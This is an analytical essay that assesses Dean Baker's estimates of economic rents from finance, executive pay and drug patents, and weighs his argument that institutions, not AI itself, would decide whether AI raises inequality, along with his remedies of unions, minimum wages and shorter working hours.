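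Nearly half of Baker's total for finance comes from the cost of running private health insurance and workplace retirement accounts. Retirement accounts cost savers 0.95 percent of their assets a year, compared with 0.29 percent for the federal government's plan for its own employees. Closing that gap would save $91 billion a year. These savings may well be real, but much of the money pays claims processors, sales staff and other office workers, so cutting this waste would help customers without taking much from the top 1 percent.

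### Executive pay

A company's board of directors sets its chief executive's pay on behalf of the shareholders, but Baker (2016) argues in *The Political Economy of an Anti-Rent-Seeking Equality Agenda* that directors largely owe their jobs to top management. Directors who object to a raise risk angering their colleagues, while more than 99 percent of all directors who stand for reelection win. He suggests that directors should lose their own pay if shareholders vote down the chief executive's pay.

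The usual defense of high executive pay is that companies have grown, so small differences in ability are worth more. At a company worth $100 billion, a chief executive who raises its value by 0.1 percent more than a rival would have adds $100 million. Baker answers that large, profitable companies in other wealthy countries pay their chief executives half or a third as much. He also cites research showing that executives' pay rises with profits they did nothing to earn, as when oil executives are paid more because world oil prices jumped. This is good evidence that some of the pay is rent, though it does not show how much.

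Baker estimated the amount from a finding by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, who estimated that the top five executives at public companies received 10 percent of after-tax profits in the late 1990s. At that rate, they would have received $141 billion in 2014. Cutting their pay by 50 to 75 percent would save $70 billion to $105 billion. He then doubled these figures, assuming that other managers, university presidents and hospital executives would also earn less.

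Baker accepts that shareholders would benefit most from lower pay for chief executives, which fits poorly with his view that lower pay at the top mainly lowers prices. Rich households own most corporate stock, so part of the money would go from chief executives to other people in the top 1 percent.

### Patents, copyrights and the price of drugs

Since the 1970s, Congress and the courts have lengthened copyrights from a maximum of 56 years to 95 and allowed patents on life forms, software and business methods. Baker's most detailed example of the cost of this protection is prescription drugs. In the 2015 paper, he calculates how much Americans would have saved in 2014 if the government had paid for research directly and let any company make any drug.

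| Billions of 2014 dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spending on drugs | 423.5 | 423.5 |
| Cost of the same drugs without patents | 84.7 | 42.4 |
| Cost of replacing patent-funded research | 108.0 | 48.0 |
| Net saving | 230.8 | 333.2 |

Baker assumed that drugs would cost 10 to 20 percent as much without patents. Drug companies spent about $72 billion on research, and he assumed that publicly funded research would cost either a third less or 50 percent more than that. The paper's text gives savings of $210 billion and $312 billion, but these assumptions lead to the figures in its table instead.

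Even if drug prices fell only to 20 percent of their current level, public research could cost four times what companies now spend on research and still leave a saving. It matters more whether a public system would discover as many useful drugs. Khan (2021), in *Are Patents Monopolies?*, objects that critics compare patents with an imaginary market in which "the invention already exists".

In CEPR's *a free market approach to healthcare*, Baker replies that everyone agrees public money pays for excellent basic research, and that no sharp line separates it from drug development. In *The Washington Post Op-Ed Page Doesn’t Always Like Free Markets*, he suggests that private companies could compete for research contracts lasting 10 to 20 years and publish their results so that others could build on them.

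This plan is plausible, but success in basic research does not show that a government would choose well among drugs to test. A company loses its own money when it backs a bad drug, while a contractor may lose little. Baker's proposal in *Rigged* to start with public trials in one field, such as cancer, would provide some of the missing evidence.

The case for weakening patents is stronger than the case for replacing them. In *Growth and Intellectual Property*, Boldrin and Levine (2006) used a standard model in which patents encourage invention, and still found that protection should shrink as markets grow. A company that spends $1 billion developing a drug and earns $100 million a year from it under patent needs ten years to recover its costs, but only five if the market doubles. A shorter patent would still prevent some less profitable inventions, but it would lower the price of all the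 others sooner.

Baker later put the cost of all intellectual property much higher, at close to $1 trillion a year (Baker 2018, *Is Intellectual Property the Root of All Evil?*). This is the whole gap between protected and free-market prices, without subtracting the cost of the research and creative work that patents and copyrights now finance. The later figure also covers many more goods. The 2015 total assumed that savings on everything else would equal those on drugs, while Baker's slides for a 2018 talk list 13 categories that add up to $827 billion.

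The list includes $40 billion of the $50 billion Americans spent on newspapers and magazines, and $78 billion of the $97 billion they spent on cable, satellite television and radio. Somebody would still have to pay the reporters and film crews, so the net saving must be well below the price gap. This also applies to Baker's more recent figure of $560 billion a year for drugs alone. He would triple or quadruple the roughly $50 billion the government was spending on biomedical research, which would reduce the saving to $410 billion to $460 billion.

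### How much of the rise in inequality could these rents explain?

The 2015 paper's high estimate of the rents is 8.5 percent of GDP, which Baker notes is roughly equal to the rise in the top 1 percent's share of income between 1979 and 2012. But he is comparing rents in one year with a change over 33 years. Rents that were just as large in 1979 could add to inequality without explaining why it rose.

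Drug patents pass this test. Drug spending rose from 0.64 percent of GDP in 1980 to 2.44 percent in 2014. If rents made up the same share of spending in both years, they grew by 1.0 to 1.4 percent of GDP. Executive pay passes too, because even a 75 percent cut would leave chief executives further ahead of the typical worker than they were in the late 1970s. Almost all of Baker's estimate for executive pay, about 0.8 to 1.2 percent of GDP, is therefore growth since then. Securities trading grew by about 1.5 percent of GDP, though some of that growth was surely useful.

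His other estimates explain less of the rise. Spending on the other patented and copyrighted goods listed in the paper grew only from 2.3 to 2.9 percent of GDP. The paper gives no earlier figure for the rents of doctors and lawyers, whose professions restricted entry long before 1980. The estimates for drugs, executive pay and trading together suggest that rents grew by 2 to 4 percent of GDP.

Not all of that money went to the top 1 percent. Baker concedes that some of the savings from weaker patents and copyrights would come from people who are not wealthy. To show that much of the money reaches the rich, he classified the fortunes of the 100 richest Americans and attributed 43.5 percent of their combined wealth to intellectual property, wholly or in part. This figure is probably too high because he counts people such as Facebook's founders, although much of that company's value comes from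 how hard it is for users to leave a network that all their friends use.

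## Would AI raise inequality, on Baker's account?

Baker forecasts that AI will not bring a productivity boom. He also argues that if one did come, laws and institutions would determine who gained from it, and this argument could hold even if his forecast is wrong. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026) wrote that even growth of more than 3 percent a year would be easy to share "with the right institutional structure".

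### Is AI bringing a productivity boom?

In *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* (September 2026), Baker saw "almost no evidence of an effect of AI on employment to date". He accepted that AI was raising productivity, but cited studies that projected a smaller effect than the 1995–2005 technology boom had. He also discussed signs of an AI investment bubble in Graham and Janis's *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!* (October 2026).

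US output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6 percent for that quarter alone, but single quarters are erratic. The Bureau put average growth at 2.2 percent a year from late 2019, when the current business cycle began, through 2025. That is faster than the 1.3 percent a year that Baker gave in 2023 for the period since 2006, but well below the postwar 3.0 percent. About half of the time between late 2019 and the end of 2025 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

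Some of the pickup in productivity may have nothing to do with AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that companies kept spare workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let them go. Cutting spare workers gives output per hour only a one-time boost.

Baker cites the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) as a fellow skeptic. The CBO (2026) expects generative AI to raise productivity growth only slightly. Its forecast adds 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain), according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). After ten years, businesses would produce about 1 percent more from the same labor and capital.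 In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the CBO projects that the whole economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, too slow for a boom like the postwar one.

CBO based this forecast on economic developments up to early December 2025, so it could not account for what AI agents did in 2026. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost from AI, though he doubted anybody could know.

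The agents can already do large pieces of skilled work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. But more code does not always mean more useful software. According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

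Even real time savings can be hard to see in national figures. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review of the research, reports that AI cut the time spent on various tasks by 15 to more than 50 percent. If AI saves 30 percent of the time on tasks that fill a tenth of all working hours, the economy saves 3 percent of its hours. Spread over five years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a valuable gain but not a boom. The total would rise quickly if AI agents took over more kinds of work, as they are now doing in programming.

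The same review found little sign of economy-wide job losses through 2025, and the effects it did find were mostly in entry-level work in highly exposed occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Newer studies question whether AI was the cause. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings did fall more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT. They thought rising interest rates fit the timing better. If they are right, the early damage to young workers came from interest rate policy, which is on Baker's list.

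Baker's forecast fits the figures so far, but it is less reliable as a guide to the future because most of the evidence behind it concerns weaker AI than companies now use. Even if overall growth is slow, AI could still harm particular groups, since automation can lower one group's pay while saving employers little.

### Who would own the gains?

Baker first applied his argument about Bill Gates and software copyright to AI in 2023, after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about job losses. Baker wrote in *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth* that if AI increased inequality, the cause would be "how we have chosen to regulate AI, not AI itself".

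A program costs almost nothing to copy, so without patents and copyrights, competitors would drive down its price and most of the benefit would go to users. Baker also blames nondisclosure agreements, in which employees promise to keep secret what they learn at work. If courts refused to enforce these agreements, an engineer who left an AI company could take its training methods to a competitor or publish them.

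In *AI, Job Loss, and Productivity Growth*, Baker (2023) imagines what freely available AI could do for medicine. A technician enters a patient's test results, and the system identifies a heart or kidney problem. The technician might earn less than a third of a doctor's pay, and patients would get most of their care this way. Insurers would pay out less, so employers would pay lower premiums and could raise wages. AI could also draft wills and legal briefs, which would reduce what people pay lawyers. In this scenario, AI would narrow the income gap between professionals and everyone else.

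Doctors could stop diagnostic software from lowering medical bills by using their political influence to keep laws that let only doctors diagnose patients. The software might then only save doctors time. This is Baker's most convincing example, because the outcome depends directly on the licensing law.

Someone would still have to pay to develop AI that nobody could monopolize. Baker points to Moderna's Covid vaccine. The US government paid the company roughly $1 billion to develop and test the vaccine but let it control the result, and Moderna's rising stock created five billionaires. Baker would have the government pay for such work and make the results freely available.

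### Would AI companies stay rich without patents and copyrights?

The comparison with Microsoft is imperfect because Microsoft sold copies of Windows, which buyers could duplicate, while leading AI companies mostly sell access to models that run on computers they control. Customers receive answers to their requests but not the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Abolishing copyright would not give anyone access to the weights.

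Weaker nondisclosure agreements would help competitors learn how a company trained its model, but would not require the company to hand over the model. Baker's point about contracts applies more directly to terms of service. Leading AI companies forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. If courts did not enforce this ban, competitors could imitate new models more cheaply, although companies could still block the accounts of customers they caught.

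Copyright can also cost AI companies money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Weaker copyright would have saved it some or all of that.

Scale also protects the leading companies. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Few competitors could raise that much, even if they could legally copy every idea. Spending on this scale would also strain a publicly funded alternative. By Baker's figures, the government was spending about $50 billion a year on biomedical research,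 and Anthropic's commitments alone equal about 18 years of that.

Anthropic nevertheless had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Much of what its customers pay therefore goes to the owners of data centers and the makers of chips. Patents on chip designs contribute to the scarcity of chips, as do US export controls, which keep many of the best ones from Chinese developers. But a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build under any rules.

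Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial test of what Baker wants. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output from its open-weight R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a closed model with similar scores on many tests. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, also Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. In an article listed on CEPR's *Artificial Intelligence* page, Baker argues that Chinese competition could lower costs and limit extreme wealth.

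Yet Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when customers had cheaper alternatives. Many evidently pay a lot for a model that is a few months ahead. If progress slowed, open models could catch up and the high prices would probably fall. If the leading companies used their own AI to move ahead faster, their lead could become more valuable, with or without patents.

Baker wrote in 2023 that without patents, copyrights and enforceable nondisclosure agreements, it was "almost impossible to imagine" AI leading to inequality. This claim overstates the case, because secrecy, computing power and a head start would still generate large incomes for AI companies. His broader claim that rules affect who profits is more plausible, but the rules that matter most for AI may be competition law, chip policy and conditions on public funding.

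### Unions, minimum wages and shorter hours

In September 2026 Baker proposed using policies that the United States has used before to share the gains from any AI boom. He put unions first. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with about 6 percent now. He would adopt Canadian policies, above all arbitration when a new union and an employer cannot agree on a first contract. Without arbitration, a company can stall until the union gives up.

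He would also raise the minimum wage. It grew roughly in step with productivity until 1968, and by his figures it would be close to $28 an hour today if it had kept pace. The federal minimum is $7.25 (Baker 2026, *On the Money*). A $28 minimum would exceed the current median wage, so it would directly raise pay for more than half of the workforce, provided they kept their jobs. Baker expects another 20 to 30 percent of workers to gain indirectly as employers adjusted other wages.

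Baker's evidence that this would be safe is that unemployment was below 4 percent in 1968. But the minimum wage was then only about half the median, so the 1960s do not show what would happen if it were higher than the median. Cheap AI adds to the risk, because a higher wage gives employers more reason to replace people. Nearly all of the effect Baker wants would come from making up for productivity growth since 1968. If Congress instead tied today's $7.25 to future productivity, and productivity grew by 3 percent a year, the minimum would be only $9.74 after ten years.

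His remaining proposal is to shorten the working week and require paid vacation. He points out that 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week take as many hours as 300 million jobs at 20. Western Europeans have already taken part of their productivity gains as free time, and Baker says their working year is roughly 20 percent shorter than the American one.

Productivity growth of 3 percent a year for ten years would raise output per hour by 34 percent. Workers could then produce in about 30 hours what they now produce in 40. Whether they could afford to work 30 hours depends on their hourly pay. The table shows the weekly pay of someone who initially earns $25 an hour, or $1,000 a week.

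| Hours per week after ten years | If hourly pay keeps up with productivity ($33.60) | If hourly pay rises only 10 percent ($27.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1,344 | $1,100 |
| 36 | $1,210 | $990 |
| 32 | $1,075 | $880 |
| 30 | $1,008 | $825 |

Baker suggests a workweek of 36 or 32 hours. Either would leave this worker with more money and more free time if pay keeps up with productivity, but would mean a pay cut if it does not. Shorter hours can spread work among more people but do not give workers a larger share of what a company earns, so this proposal depends on unions or a tight job market to raise hourly pay.

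The 40-hour standard comes from the Fair Labor Standards Act, which Baker dates to 1937, though Congress passed it in 1938. The law allows longer weeks but makes employers pay at least one and a half times the normal rate for the extra hours. It exempts many salaried professionals, including most lawyers and many programmers, who are among the people whose work AI can now do. A shorter standard week would do little for them unless Congress also narrowed the exemptions.

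### What if employers no longer need workers?

Baker is confident mainly because the United States has had fast productivity growth before. In 2023 he considered an Oxford estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation within perhaps a decade or two. If AI eliminated that many jobs over 20 years while total output stayed the same, productivity would grow by about 3.2 percent a year, close to the postwar rate. The postwar economy grew instead of cutting jobs, and wages rose.

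But employers in those decades still needed people, because a machine that took over one part of a job usually left other parts that only a person could do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled what happens when machines stop leaving such work for people. In their model, work consists of tasks that differ in complexity, and machines gradually become able to do the more complex ones. As long as enough tasks remain that only people can do, automation can raise wages. If machines do nine of the ten steps in building a house, houses get cheaper, builders put up more of them, and they need more people for the tenth step.

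Wages in the model can rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can get and enough of them are very complex. They collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it, because once a machine can do the tenth step for $3 an hour, no builder has to pay a person more than that. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment creates equipment for them to use.

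This is a serious problem for Baker's remedies, because they all work through jobs. A strike does not hurt an employer that can replace the strikers with software. A minimum wage does nothing for someone nobody wants to hire, and shorter hours cannot spread work that machines do more cheaply. Economists could not predict the problem from the rate of productivity growth alone, because the model's outcome depends on which tasks are left for people.

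Baker can reply that the economy is nowhere near this point. In *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the “Which Way Is Up?” Problem* (2024), he reckoned that people who expected AI to take all the jobs must have in mind productivity growth of perhaps 5 or 6 percent a year. At 5 percent, output per hour would rise by 63 percent in a decade, and the official figures would show it well before then. Employers may also still need most workers for a long time after AI starts to displace some. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, which they do not offer as a prediction, the number of workers falls by 6 percent and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Unions and minimum wages could still do a lot for the other 94 percent.

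His argument about ownership would still hold under full automation, because somebody would own the machines and the law would define what the owners could keep. Free copying of AI models would make many services cheap, but people with no wages would still need money for housing and food. The remedies would therefore have to include an income that did not depend on a job, and Baker has been cool toward the best-known proposals. He wrote in 2024 that a guaranteed income should not be a top priority while millions of parents could not afford child care, though he was assuming that AI would not take all the jobs. In an interview with Graham and Janis, he discussed why Senator Bernie Sanders's idea of an AI sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund, might backfire.

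### Should policy target AI itself?

Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute agree with Baker that AI need not hurt workers, but they put more weight on employers' power to set pay. In their view, an employer with that power can use almost any new technology to keep more of what its workers produce. They therefore favor strengthening workers' bargaining power in general and see little use for labor policies aimed specifically at AI.

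Bivens and Zipperer illustrate this with the hiring software of the mid-2010s, which often rejected anyone who had been out of work for six months. Some people proposed banning the practice. A ban might have helped one unemployed applicant get a job, but another would have missed out, because there were too few jobs. More spending in the economy would have created more jobs, and long-term unemployment did fall quickly once the job market improved. Like Baker's remedies, this approach works only while employers need people, and Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge that AI could be the exception.

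Acemoglu wants governments to influence which technologies companies build. In testimony to the US Senate, he argued that trying to build machines that match people at every mental task distracts from more beneficial uses, such as tools that help workers take on new and more complex tasks (Acemoglu, 2023). He also believed that machines this capable were not feasible within the next several decades, a view that is much harder to defend after the advances of 2026.

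Baker's medical technician is the kind of worker Acemoglu wants AI to help. Acemoglu would encourage companies to develop the diagnostic tool, while Baker would make it free to copy and would change the licensing law so that the technician could use it. Steering AI toward helping workers may be harder with general-purpose models than with earlier machines, because the same model can help a programmer or do the programmer's job alone. Governments may therefore have more influence over how employers use AI than over what developers build.
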